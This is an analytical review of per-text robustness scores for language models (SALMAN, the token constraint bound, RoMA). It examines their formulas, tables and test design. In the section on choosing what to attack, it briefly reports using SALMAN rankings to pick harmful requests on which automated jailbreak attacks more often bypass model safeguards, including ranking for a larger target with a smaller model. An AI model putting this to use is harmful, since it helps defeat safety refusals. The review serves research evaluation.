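DMD(p, q) = Σ α_i² λ_i / Σ α_i²

‖Vᵀ(e_p − e_q)‖² = Σ α_i² β_i² λ_i³

The β_i depend on the length chosen for each eigenvector. The DMD is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, by the first formula. If the pair lines up with a single eigenvector k, so that every other α_i is zero, the DMD is λ_k. The second expression then becomes α_k² β_k² λ_k³, which contains the cube of the DMD. The same argument for W gives the inverse cube.

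The two sides are proportional only if α_k² β_k² is also the same for all pairs, and it generally isn't. When a pair lines up with one eigenvector, α_k² equals the pair's input resistance, which varies from pair to pair. The value of β_k depends on how the eigenvectors are scaled. Scaling them so that vᵀ L_Y v = 1, as is common for problems of this type, makes β_k² equal to 1/λ_k and reduces the cube to a square. Scaling them so that vᵀ L_X v = 1 leaves only the first power.

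The square shows how much the first assumption matters. The pair 1–4 lines up exactly with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is 4. The pair 1–2 doesn't line up with any eigenvector, and its DMD of 1.33 is an average of the eigenvalues 4 and 1, with weights of 1/9 and 8/9. With all the β_i set to 1, the eigenvector expression for stretching and the cubed DMD both rank 1–4 as the worse pair, but by very different ratios. The eigenvector expression is 48 for 1–4 and 6 for 1–2, a ratio of 8. The cubed DMDs are 64 and 2.37, a ratio of 27.

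The cube is therefore better understood as a choice of weighting than as a consequence of the theory. Any positive power would rank single pairs in the same order, but the choice of power matters once SALMAN averages over a text's neighbours, because cubing gives more weight to extreme distortion. A text with one neighbour at a DMD of 5 and nine at 1 scores 13.4, while a text with all ten neighbours at 2 scores 8. Without the cube, the scores would be 1.4 and 2, and the second text would count as more fragile.

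### No score for a text on its own

A SALMAN score depends on the text, the model and the dataset. A text on its own has no neighbours, so it can't be scored. To score a new customer message, an evaluator would have to add it to a collection of similar messages and work out its place in both graphs.

A text's score depends on the other texts in the collection. Removing text 4 from the example, without adding new edges, leaves both graphs as the chain 1–2–3. Every DMD is then 1, and the score of text 1 falls from 33.4 to 2, although neither the text nor the model has changed. A single deletion would usually matter less in a large dataset, but the example shows why scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

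The neighbours are also different texts, not variants of the one being scored. The closest review may differ by only a few words in a dense region of the dataset, but in a sparse region it may have a different subject and length, and the distance to it gives little indication of what a typo would do. The method assumes that a model that stretches the distances between a text and its neighbours also reacts strongly to much smaller changes. Cheng and colleagues test this assumption by altering the highest- and lowest-ranked texts.

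### The token constraint bound

In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose the token constraint bound, a measure that works for a single text. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference as *How Stable Is the Next Token?*. The bound concerns the moment just before a model produces its next token, when it has condensed the whole prompt into one final hidden state h. The model multiplies h by an output matrix, which has one row w_i for each token in its vocabulary, to get a score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities o_i.

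Suppose something moves the hidden state by a small amount Δh. The probabilities then change by approximately JΔh, where the matrix J contains the rate of change of each probability with respect to each coordinate of h. The length of this change is at most ‖J‖ times the length of Δh, where ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. If the evaluator tolerates a change of length ε in the probabilities, the hidden state may move by up to

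δ = ε / ‖J‖ = ε / √( Σ o_i² ‖w_i − μ‖² ), with μ = Σ o_j w_j

The vector μ is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by probability. The bound δ is large when the probable tokens have vectors close to that average.

If there are only two possible tokens, one has probability o, and the vectors are a distance D apart, the formula becomes δ = ε / (√2 · o(1 − o) · D). For ε = 1 and D = 1, the bound is 2.8 at a probability of 50%, 7.9 at 90% and 71 at 99%. The bound grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%.

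To compute the bound, an evaluator needs the final hidden state and the whole output matrix, which is part of the model's parameters. The evaluator runs the model once and doesn't need to compute gradients through the earlier layers, because the formula gives the only derivative required. This is practical for a model that the evaluator can download, but not for one that returns only text.

### A stable distribution is not always a stable answer

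Liu and colleagues describe the bound as the largest disturbance the hidden state can withstand before the top prediction changes significantly. The formula instead measures how quickly the probabilities as a whole begin to change.

In the two-token example, the logits differ by about 2.2 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, so moving the hidden state by 2.2 in the right direction makes the tokens equally likely. Moving any further in that direction changes the top token, yet the bound is 7.9. Part of the discrepancy comes from the tolerance, ε. Liu and colleagues set it to 1.0 in all their experiments because they compare only relative values, but a change of length 0.57 in the probabilities is enough to go from 90–10 to 50–50. A smaller ε would shrink the bound, but at a tie the bound would still be positive however small ε is, even though the slightest movement can change the top token.

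Flat distributions make this worse. Suppose 100 tokens each have a probability of 1% and a vector at distance 1 from the average. With ε = 1, the bound is 10. For two tokens at 50% each, with vectors at the same distance, the bound is 1.4. By this measure the first prediction is seven times as stable, although neither has a single most likely token.

Liu and colleagues computed the bound for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on 309 varied prompts. The bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, which is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 100 when 100 tokens share it equally. Its correlation with the top token's lead over the runner-up, measured in logits, was −0.40, so a higher bound tended to go with a narrower lead. On 360 prompts modified to produce confident predictions, the correlation with the lead was 0.62 and the correlation with effective vocabulary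 size was only 0.08. The bound therefore seems more informative for comparing predictions that are already confident.

Liu and colleagues also checked that the bound depends on more than the probabilities. They moved the vectors of the ten strongest competitors halfway towards the top token's vector, or the same distance away from it, while holding the hidden state and the probabilities fixed. Moving them closer raised the bound and moving them away lowered it for 90% of the prompts. This confirms how the formula behaves but is not evidence about real instability, because changing the token vectors in an actual model would also change the probabilities.

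### Does a higher bound go with sturdier prompts?

In the most useful test, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing prompts. They improved one set by making the correct answer as probable as possible, and another by raising accuracy and the bound together. They then varied the inputs, for instance by paraphrasing questions, replacing words with synonyms or reordering the worked examples in the prompt.

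| Prompts | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy on varied inputs | Average bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 25% | 15.4 |
| Chosen for a probable answer | 70% | 40% | 18.2 |
| Chosen with the help of the bound | 72% | 65% | 35.8 |

The two improved sets are almost equally accurate on unaltered inputs, so the difference in worst-case accuracy is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues give no error margins for it. Another comparison used questions that the model often got wrong from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Prompts chosen with the help of the bound raised accuracy from 40% to 70% and worst-case accuracy from 15% to 30%. The higher accuracy could itself explain much of the gain in worst-case accuracy. Liu and colleagues also call the table "illustrative of observed trends", so it is unclear how literally to take its figures.

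The average bounds are also hard to interpret. They range from 15 to 36 in the table above and from 772 to 6,626 in the other comparison. Since the bound has no upper limit, a few near-certain predictions can dominate an average, and the bound for one prompt reached 49,450. Medians or ranks would be less sensitive to such extremes.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 opening phrases that differed in how close their meaning was to a target phrase. The bound rose with distance from the target, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variation. This is evidence against their expectation that good prompts lead to higher bounds.

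Liu and colleagues' most instructive case is a word problem about Felix, who earns $0.25 for each branch he trims. He earned $60 trimming branches from 12 trees, and the question asks for the average number of branches per tree. The model correctly answered 20, with a bound of 8.20. Liu and colleagues then added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero, and the bound rose to 46.97. When they also removed the worked examples and told the model to solve the problem algebraically, the answer was still wrong and the bound reached 49,450.

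The Felix problem also shows that the bound may be a poor guide to the effect of changing the text. The first two prompts differ only in the remark about working days. The second has nearly six times the bound of the first, yet deleting the remark from it would restore the correct answer. The token constraint bound covers small movements of the hidden state at the end of the computation. The effect of adding or deleting a phrase passes through every layer before it reaches that state, and can move the state much further than the bound allows.

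## Do these scores pick out the inputs that are in fact unstable?

Cheng and colleagues tested the SALMAN score by editing the highest-scored and lowest-scored texts. In all their comparisons, the edits moved the model's representations of the highest-scored texts further. This is evidence that the score is related to fragility, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model's answers change, and it provides little information about texts in the middle of the ranking.

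### Editing the top and bottom 1%

For each model and dataset, Cheng and colleagues took the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. They deleted, inserted or swapped parts of each text and controlled the size of the edits using Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the model's output embeddings before and after the edit.

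| Model | SST-2, lowest scores | SST-2, highest scores | MNLI, lowest scores | MNLI, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9911 | 0.8711 | 0.9902 | 0.9410 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9992 | 0.9895 | 0.9993 | 0.9926 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9955 | 0.9404 | 0.9971 | 0.9650 |
| ALBERT | 0.9959 | 0.8279 | 0.9953 | 0.8709 |
| GPT-2 | 0.9990 | 0.9153 | 0.9993 | 0.9904 |
| LLaMA-7B-v2 | 0.9867 | 0.9160 | 0.9925 | 0.9842 |

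For BERT on SST-2, these similarities correspond to angles of about 8 degrees in the low-scored group and 29 degrees in the high-scored group. For LLaMA-7B-v2 on MNLI, the angles are about 7 and 10 degrees. The gap is smaller on MNLI than on SST-2 for all six models. Cheng and colleagues give no error margins, and they don't report how similar the embeddings of two unrelated texts are in each model. Without that baseline, it's hard to judge how large a shift a similarity of 0.98 represents.

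A high rank also does not mean that a text is fragile in absolute terms, because every dataset has a top 1%. RoBERTa's highest-scored SST-2 texts kept a similarity of 0.9895, while LLaMA-7B-v2's lowest-scored ones kept 0.9867, although similarities from different models are only roughly comparable. Someone who sent the top 1% to human reviewers could therefore be sending them quite stable texts.

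Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison for GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B-v2 with more elaborate edits from the software packages spaCy and TextAttack. The low-scored group was again more stable in all eight comparisons. The widest gap was between 0.9548 and 0.8941, and the narrowest was between 0.9945 and 0.9831.

### How simpler rankings did

A new score should also beat ways of ranking texts that take less compute. Cheng and colleagues tried two on GPT-2, using spaCy to edit the texts. The Euclidean ranking uses the length of each text's embedding, and the Jacobian ranking uses gradients of the output with respect to the input. A positive gap in the table means the texts ranked as robust were more stable.

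| Ranking | SST-2, robust / fragile | Gap | MNLI, robust / fragile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.9953 / 0.9986 | −0.0033 | 0.9918 / 0.9898 | 0.0020 |
| Jacobian | 0.9964 / 0.9965 | −0.0001 | 0.9942 / 0.9793 | 0.0149 |
| SALMAN | 0.9981 / 0.9772 | 0.0209 | 0.9995 / 0.9730 | 0.0265 |

On SST-2, the texts that the Euclidean ranking rated fragile moved less than the ones it rated robust. Cheng and colleagues print this gap as 0.0033, without the minus sign, which makes it look like a weak success. The Jacobian ranking does no better than chance on SST-2, but on MNLI its gap is more than half of SALMAN's.

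The comparison omits the most obvious baseline, the model's own confidence score. A small change to the input is presumably more likely to flip a label when the classifier is 51% sure of it than when it is 99% sure, and an evaluator gets this number from the same single pass through the model. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether SALMAN identifies unstable inputs better than confidence does.

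### Edits of equal size can differ in effect

Levenshtein distance measures how much of a text has changed, but not how much the change affects its meaning. SST-2 contains both full sentences and fragments of a few words. Deleting "not" from "not funny" reverses its meaning, while deleting one word from a 30-word sentence often does little. If the high-scored group contained more short texts, the group's embeddings would move further even in a model that was equally stable everywhere. Cheng and colleagues don't report the lengths of the texts in the two groups.

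The kind of edit matters even between edits of similar severity. *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) covers ten language models that reason in steps, and about 11,150 variants of 1,530 problems. After matching for severity, paraphrases and synonym swaps changed the final answer more often than reformatting or reordering did, by an average of 19.69 percentage points.

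One of Cheng and colleagues' measures may indicate that the two groups were edited by different amounts. BERTScore uses embeddings to measure how similar two texts are, and they report 0.9965 for the high-scored group and 0.9992 for the low-scored group. They treat the lower figure as a sign of fragility but don't specify which texts they compared. If they compared the original and edited inputs, the lower figure would only show that the edits changed the high-scored texts slightly more.

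### A moved embedding or a changed answer?

SALMAN calculates its score from a model's internal representations, and the main test measures how far those representations move when a text is edited. The edited texts were not in the graphs, so the test isn't circular, but the two measurements could still agree for reasons that have little to do with the model's answers. If a model spreads out one region of its last layer, texts in that region will tend to have high scores and to move a long way when edited, whether or not the model's predicted label changes.

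The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a more direct measure of instability. It measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero if they are identical. For GPT-2 on SST-2, the divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the edit averaged 0.19 in the high-scored group and less than one millionth in the low-scored group. These averages do not show how many labels changed.

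Suppose the divergence is computed over the two sentiment labels. Its average would be 0.19 if the model's confidence fell from 99% to 79% on every text, without changing any labels. The average would also be 0.19 if confidence in the original label fell from 99% to 1% on about 4% of the texts and stayed the same on the rest. Counting the flipped labels would distinguish these cases with almost no extra computation, since the evaluator has already run the model on the edited texts.

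Other measurements on GPT-2 show how far two reasonable measures can diverge. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways. When they raised the share of randomly replaced characters from 30% to 50%, the distance between GPT-2's generated text and its original output rose from 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model's negative log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, fell from 7.2 to 6.7. Replacing half the tokens at random changed the generated text less (0.67) but raised the negative log-likelihood to 10.2. Similarity between hidden states ranked the corruptions in a third order, related to the others but not identical. Chan and colleagues conclude that a robustness claim based on a single measure can mislead.

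### The number of neighbours varied with the test

Cheng and colleagues changed k, the number of nearest neighbours in SALMAN's graphs, from test to test. For GPT-2 on MNLI, they set k to 50 for simple edits, 70 for spaCy's edits and 20 for TextAttack's.

This is awkward for a score meant to rate texts before anyone edits them. An evaluator who doesn't know what changes users will make can't choose between k = 20 and k = 70. Each k also produces a different ranking, so the results with three kinds of edits don't show that one ranking works for all three. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how they chose the values. If they picked the ones that gave the clearest contrast, a new user should expect smaller gaps. The Euclidean and Jacobian rankings have no such setting.

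The paper checks the effect of k, the number of neighbours, in one case, GPT-2 on SST-2. The KL divergence in the high-scored group was 0.11 with 15 neighbours, 0.10 with 20 and 0.19 with 30, while in the low-scored group it stayed at or near zero. The direction of the result therefore seems stable, but its size nearly doubles between 20 and 30 neighbours. The main results use the figure for 30, although the listed settings for GPT-2 on SST-2 are 10 and 20.

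### Fragile to which attack?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (Raina and Gales, 2023) ranked film reviews and tweets by the smallest change that let an attack program flip the label. It predates SALMAN, which Cheng and colleagues describe as the first work to rank individual texts by robustness. A measure based on harmonic functions, for free-text answers, also predates SALMAN.

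Raina and Gales attacked three classifiers with TextFooler and recorded how small a change was enough to flip the prediction for each text. They then trained small neural networks to recognise the most easily flipped texts from a classifier's last-layer embeddings alone. They used these detectors to predict which texts would be easy to flip in ELECTRA, a model the detectors had not been trained on.

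The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that really are fragile with the share of fragile texts that the detector flags, and its maximum is 1. The detectors had an F1 score of 0.46 on film reviews and 0.52 on tweets, compared with 0.24 and 0.46 for a ranking by ELECTRA's own confidence. This supports the idea behind SALMAN, because the embeddings of unedited texts evidently contain some information about fragility that confidence scores don't. But ranking by confidence did almost as well as the detectors at finding the film reviews that were hardest to flip, with 0.45 against 0.48.

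The advantage disappeared when the attack was changed to BAE, a program that uses BERT to propose replacement words. The detectors trained on TextFooler's results were no better than confidence at finding the texts that BAE could easily flip. Raina and Gales then ranked the texts by how easily each program could flip them. The rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.03 and 0.17 for every model and dataset they tried.

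They attribute this to the programs' different rules for choosing replacement words. A text may have a damaging synonym in TextFooler's list but none among the words that BERT would propose. Four attack programs, run with their standard settings, each fooled the classifiers on 61% to 85% of the film reviews that the classifiers had labelled correctly. At least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98% of those reviews. Morris and colleagues had shown that these settings allow many changes of meaning, so the true figures are probably lower.

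The SALMAN score gives each text a single number, so it cannot match two rankings that hardly agree with each other. At best, it either captures what different kinds of fragility have in common or fits one kind and misses others. To find out which, an evaluator would have to fix k, compute one ranking and test it against several kinds of edits.

### Distortion that helps a classifier

The SALMAN score counts the stretching and shrinking of distances as fragility even when a classifier needs it, so it can rank texts in the wrong order. For example, a review in the middle of the positive class scores about 64 if the model has shrunk its distances to all ten neighbours to a quarter of their original size. A review close to the boundary between the classes scores only 8.2 if the model has quadrupled its distance to one negative neighbour and left the other nine distances unchanged. The first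 review ranks as far more fragile, although a small edit is more likely to change the label of the second.

Useful stretching may partly explain why the ranking works. A text has close neighbours with the opposite label mainly when it lies near the boundary, where a small edit can easily change the answer. A high score would then correctly identify the text as fragile, even though the stretching is what the classifier should do. Splitting the score into same-label and different-label pairs would test this, and the labels are available for every dataset on which Cheng and colleagues tested edits.

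This argument doesn't support counting shrinkage. The best reason to count it is that a model can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* tests for this fault by changing a pivotal word in programming problems, for example from "max" to "min". The correct program then changes too, so a model that writes the same program as before has made a mistake. But the edits in Cheng and colleagues' tests mostly represent noise that a model should ignore, so those tests do not check for this fault.

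There is evidence that shrinkage helps predict instability under such edits. Texts were ranked once by the largest stretch alone and once by the largest stretch plus the inverse of the smallest DMD. This inverse is high when the model has brought distant texts together. The table shows the gap in cosine similarity after spaCy's edits between the texts ranked as robust and those ranked as fragile.

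| Model and dataset | Gap, stretching only | Gap, stretching and shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, RTE | 0.0088 | 0.0316 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.0600 | 0.0611 |
| GPT-2, RTE | 0.0089 | 0.0255 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.0259 | 0.0354 |
| LLaMA-7B-v2, RTE | 0.0026 | 0.0144 |
| LLaMA-7B-v2, SST-2 | 0.0287 | 0.0288 |

Adding shrinkage widens the gap in all six cases, but by very different amounts. On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one text follows from another, stretching alone hardly separates the groups, and adding shrinkage makes the gap about three to six times as wide. On SST-2, the gap grows modestly for GPT-2 and negligibly for the other two models. The KL divergence follows a similar pattern. The difference between the groups rises from 0.02 to 0.29 for LLaMA-7B-v2 on RTE, but stays at about 0.006 for BERT on SST-2.

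RTE has only about 2,500 examples, so 1% of it is about 25 texts, and a few unusual ones could account for part of the improvement. Even so, six results in the same direction make it unlikely that the improvement from shrinkage is pure noise, though we can't tell from them why shrinkage helps.

This test also uses a simpler score than SALMAN's own formula, which cubes every distortion and averages over the neighbours. For GPT-2 on SST-2 with spaCy's edits, the full score gave a gap of 0.0209. Ranking by the largest stretch alone gave 0.0259, and adding shrinkage gave 0.0354. For LLaMA-7B-v2, the gaps were 0.0239, 0.0287 and 0.0288. The settings may have differed between the experiments, but these results don't suggest that cubing and averaging improve the ranking.

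### Using the ranking to choose what to attack

Cheng and colleagues also ranked 520 harmful requests by SALMAN score and found that two automated attacks got past the models' safeguards more often on the highest-scored 1% than on a random 1%. But 1% of 520 is about five requests, so swapping one or two for others could change the success rate considerably.

A broader comparison divides the requests into ten groups of 52, and the success rate falls from the most fragile group to the most robust. This is their only experiment that covers a whole ranking, and it is more persuasive than the comparison of five with five. However, it concerns refusals of harmful requests, which may behave differently from the labels of film reviews.

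They then tested whether a smaller model could rank the requests for a larger one. With Llama3-8B as the target, the attack succeeded 48% of the time on the top 1% of requests when Llama3-8B ranked them itself, and 40% of the time when GPT-2 or LLaMA2-7B did. With LLaMA2-7B as the target, the attack succeeded 56% of the time using LLaMA2-7B's own ranking and 48% using GPT-2's.

If a small open model can rank inputs for a large one, an evaluator could use the method on a commercial model whose hidden states they can't access. However, five requests with one attempt each can't produce a rate of 48%, so Cheng and colleagues presumably made several attempts per request. If they made five, the difference between 40% and 48% is two attempts out of 25. And if very different models do rank inputs similarly, the score may mostly reflect properties of the texts, such as their length or how unusual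 they are, rather than a particular model's robustness.

### Training more on the fragile texts

The score can also guide fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. Cheng and colleagues gave fragile texts more weight and robust texts less. In one scheme, the most fragile quarter of the texts can count double, and the weight falls in steps to zero for the most robust 5%. They combined the weights with ROSE, an existing training method that discards parameter updates likely to make a model less stable.

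The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on three ordinary tasks and on the corresponding tasks in AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues' collection of adversarial examples.

| Task | Ordinary, ROSE | Ordinary, ROSE with SALMAN | AdvGLUE, ROSE | AdvGLUE, ROSE with SALMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.84 | 94.84 | 37.67 | 41.22 |
| RTE | 78.34 | 78.34 | 35.49 | 40.75 |
| QNLI | 92.19 | 92.81 | 44.19 | 48.02 |

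Accuracy on AdvGLUE rose by 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points without any loss on the ordinary tasks. All the AdvGLUE results are still below 50%, which is about the accuracy of random guessing with two labels. These low scores are less surprising given that Wang and colleagues kept only examples that had fooled models based on BERT and RoBERTa.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the ranking. Any scheme that gives more weight to difficult texts might have the same effect, and Cheng and colleagues don't report a run with random weights or with weights based on the model's confidence. They also don't report how much their results vary across repeated training runs, although accuracy after fine-tuning can differ by a point or more between runs that differ only in their random seed.

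In a separate experiment without ROSE, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on CoLA and SST-2, with and without the weights. They then used the whole-model robustness score from earlier work to test eight kinds of changes to the text. The weighted models scored higher in 28 of the 32 comparisons, the same in three and lower in one. The largest increases were on CoLA, where GPT-2's score for deleted nouns rose from 0.10 to 0.47. That last increase may not be an improvement, because a model that judges grammar should react to a missing noun.

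Weighting also kept the fine-tuned models closer to their original state, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign of less overfitting. On CoLA, one measure of similarity between GPT-2's last layer before and after fine-tuning rose from 0.47 to 0.72 with weighting, and the model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.1%. On SST-2, accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. Part of the effect may come from training less, since many texts receive a weight below 1 and some a weight of 0. A run with the same total weight spread evenly over all texts would show how much the ranking contributes.

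### Independent evidence

*SPADE*, the earlier method for image classifiers, went through peer review at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. SALMAN is a preprint and, as of October 2026, appears to have no peer-reviewed version, independent replication or published criticism specifically about it.

Related work supports SALMAN's general premise. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (2025) presents evidence that the embeddings of ordinary and adversarial texts lie in separable regions. In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial inputs change the pattern of loops and cavities in the attention maps of BERT and similar models. Both results help to detect texts that someone has already altered, whereas SALMAN has to predict from an unaltered text how the model would respond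 to an attack.

The models in Cheng and colleagues' tests are also old and small by current standards. BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion parameters, but their layer-by-layer results list 12 layers, which fits the smallest version, with about 124 million. Llama3-8B, the newest and largest model, appears only in the experiments on harmful requests.

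Suitable test material already exists for somewhat newer models. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) paired 677 maths problems with equivalent versions that use different names or number formats, and tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on them. All three models are open, so an evaluator could compute a SALMAN score for each original problem and check whether the problems with high scores are the ones whose final answers change.

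## How likely is a random variant to change the answer?

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) estimates how often small random changes to an input would change a classifier's answer. Unlike the SALMAN score, it needs no other texts from a dataset, because it generates variants of the input and runs the model on each one. Levy and Katz (2021) developed RoMA for image classifiers, and Levy, Ashrov and Katz later adapted it to language models.

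Levy and Katz wanted a figure for neural networks modeled on one from aviation. Jet engines occasionally fail, so manufacturers calculate the average time between failures and use it to argue that the whole system is safe enough. Levy and Katz assume that the disturbances are accidents, such as a scratch on a camera lens, not attacks.

### From variants to a probability

For text, Levy and colleagues' method, RoMA, samples up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing words with others that have similar embeddings. For each variant, it records the runner-up score, the highest confidence the model assigns to any label other than the one it gave the original sentence. With two labels, the answer flips when this score rises above 0.50.

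RoMA then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do, their mean m and standard deviation s describe the whole curve, and the share of variants that stay below a threshold δ is

plr = Φ(z), with z = (δ − m) / s

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above its mean. If the scores fail the test, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation to each score x:

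B(x) = (x^λ − 1) / λ, or ln x if λ = 0

A standard statistics program chooses the λ that makes the scores look most normal. The transformation keeps the scores in the same order, so the same variants lie above the threshold once RoMA has transformed it too. RoMA then tests the new scores for normality, and if they also fail, it stops without giving a result.

Levy and Katz illustrate the calculation with 10,000 randomly altered versions of one image. The runner-up scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.60, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of about 96%.

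They set the threshold at 0.60 to count only confident mistakes, because they think a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. This choice raises this image's score considerably. Nearly half of the altered versions had a runner-up score above 0.50, and a wrong label with more than half the total confidence always wins, so the image would score at most 51% if every flip counted. The SST-2 experiment uses a threshold of 0.50, so this difference doesn't arise there.

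### What the runner-up score adds to a count

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 variants of each of two film reviews, and no label flips. The reviews look equally robust if the evaluator only counts flips. But the runner-up label's score averages 0.10 for one review and 0.32 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. The higher average is only 3.6 standard deviations below the 0.50 threshold. If the scores are normally distributed, about one in 6,300 variants of that review would flip the label, so 1,000 draws would usually include none.

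The 95% margin around that estimate runs from about one in 3,300 to one in 12,000. The count alone shows only that the rate is probably below one in 330.

For the other review, the threshold is eight standard deviations from the mean, and the formula gives less than one flip in a quadrillion variants. This number is unreliable because a thousand scores can show that the middle of a distribution looks like a bell curve, but not that the fit holds eight standard deviations out, where a single odd synonym could flip the label.

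Levy and Katz rejected plain counting because failures are typically so rare that it would take too many samples. This matters less for the BERT classifiers in the SST-2 experiment, which failed on about 3% of variants on average. At that rate, 1,000 variants give a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points by counting and 0.7 by fitting a normal curve, so counting would need roughly 2.3 times as many variants to be equally precise.

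### What happens when the scores are not normal

In a hypothetical review, the verdict depends on the word "delight". Nine in ten variants keep the word, and their runner-up scores average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The rest replace it, and their scores average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10. About 31% of the variants without "delight" flip the verdict, which is 3.1% of all variants.

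A single normal curve fitted to all these scores has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of about 0.126, so it puts only 0.05% of the variants above 0.50. The true share is nearly sixty times higher. The scores should fail RoMA's normality test, and the Box-Cox transformation is unlikely to help, because stretching or squeezing the scores can't merge two humps into one. A simple count would find about 31 flips in 1,000 variants, which matches the true rate.

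On SST-2, the scores were normally distributed for 81.60% of the sentences with one version of BERT and 75.07% with the other. Fewer than 13% of Levy and Katz's images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. In one of their experiments, with 1,000 variants per image, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of the images.

A sample from a normal distribution can fail the test by chance. Levy and Katz accept scores as normal only if the test's p-value is above 0.15, so about 15% of samples from a perfectly normal distribution would fail a single test. A small sample may also pass even when the distribution isn't normal. Levy and Katz suggest that increasing the sample size can sometimes turn a failure into a pass. That can help if the first sample was unlucky, but a larger sample also makes the test more sensitive, so a distribution that is slightly off is more likely to fail.

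### The check against Exact Count

Judging RoMA's accuracy requires knowing the true share of failures, which an algorithm called Exact Count can calculate for small networks. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) built Exact Count on a verifier, a program that can prove whether a region of inputs contains any failure.

Exact Count uses the verifier to check first whether the region contains a failure, then whether it contains a passing input. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half until every piece contains only failures or only passing inputs. It then adds up the sizes of the failing pieces. In one small example, a network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible combinations, 8,951 violate the requirement, a failure rate of 87.7%.

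Levy and colleagues ran both methods on a set of small synthetic networks. Exact Count finished on six of them.

| True share of passing inputs (%) | RoMA's estimate (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 79.12 | 79.24 | +0.12 |
| 44.56 | 45.56 | +1.00 |
| 31.80 | 32.06 | +0.26 |
| 89.40 | 90.36 | +0.96 |
| 49.67 | 49.52 | −0.15 |
| 4.65 | 4.59 | −0.06 |

These estimates are good, but the test is easier than the task Levy and Katz designed RoMA for. They wanted to measure rare failures, and the lowest true failure rate here is 10.6%. At such rates, plain counting with 1,000 draws would usually come within two or three percentage points of the true rate. A one-point error is tolerable when 10% of inputs fail, but it would make the estimate useless if the true rate were 0.5%.

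Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on a seventh synthetic network or on any of five networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. RoMA gave the ACAS Xu networks scores between 97% and 99%, which is closer to the range that matters in practice, but there are no exact figures to compare them with. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes RoMA as a basis for certifying AI systems and cites ACAS Xu as a network small enough for exact calculation, but the error of up to one point was measured only on the synthetic networks.

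Levy and Perl report that an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons. It takes numbers as input, whereas the BERT classifiers take text and have 110 million parameters. Marzari and colleagues found that exact counting is intractable even for moderately large networks, so nobody can repeat the check on BERT over a continuous region of inputs. The agreement on small networks makes RoMA more credible, but it doesn't establish how accurate RoMA is for a language model.

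### Two versions of BERT on film reviews

For the SST-2 experiment, Levy and colleagues used two checkpoints, or saved states, of a BERT classifier, the best-performing one and one from the end of training. Average robustness was 97.18% for the best checkpoint and 96.60% for the final one. The final checkpoint therefore failed on 3.40% of the variants, about a fifth more than the best checkpoint's 2.82%.

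The best checkpoint was more robust than the final checkpoint on both positive and negative reviews. It did better on negative reviews than on positive ones, while the final checkpoint did better on positive ones. Levy and Katz had found a similar difference between categories of images, with an average failure rate of 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

It is unclear how much the SST-2 averages depend on the normal curve. The 0.50 rule for passing variants seems to be a plain count. Levy and colleagues give a single average for each checkpoint, without separating the sentences that passed the normality test from the roughly 335 and 454 that failed it. If the averages leave out the sentences that failed, they cover different sentences for each checkpoint, which could explain part of the gap. If the averages include those sentences, the statistical guarantee doesn't cover the whole average.

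### Typos

Levy and colleagues also tested typos, replacing one letter of a sentence at a time with each of the other 25 letters of the alphabet. A sentence with 100 letters has 2,500 such variants, few enough to try them all. The team first sampled 500 sentences and 500 variants of each. The runner-up scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. One plausible reason is that a typo changes almost nothing in an unimportant word but can change a great deal in a decisive one, as in the "delight" example.

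The scores from the sample were still close to those from the exhaustive run on all 1,821 sentences:

| Checkpoint | Sampled typos (%) | All typos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 94.44 | 94.61 |
| Final | 93.94 | 93.84 |

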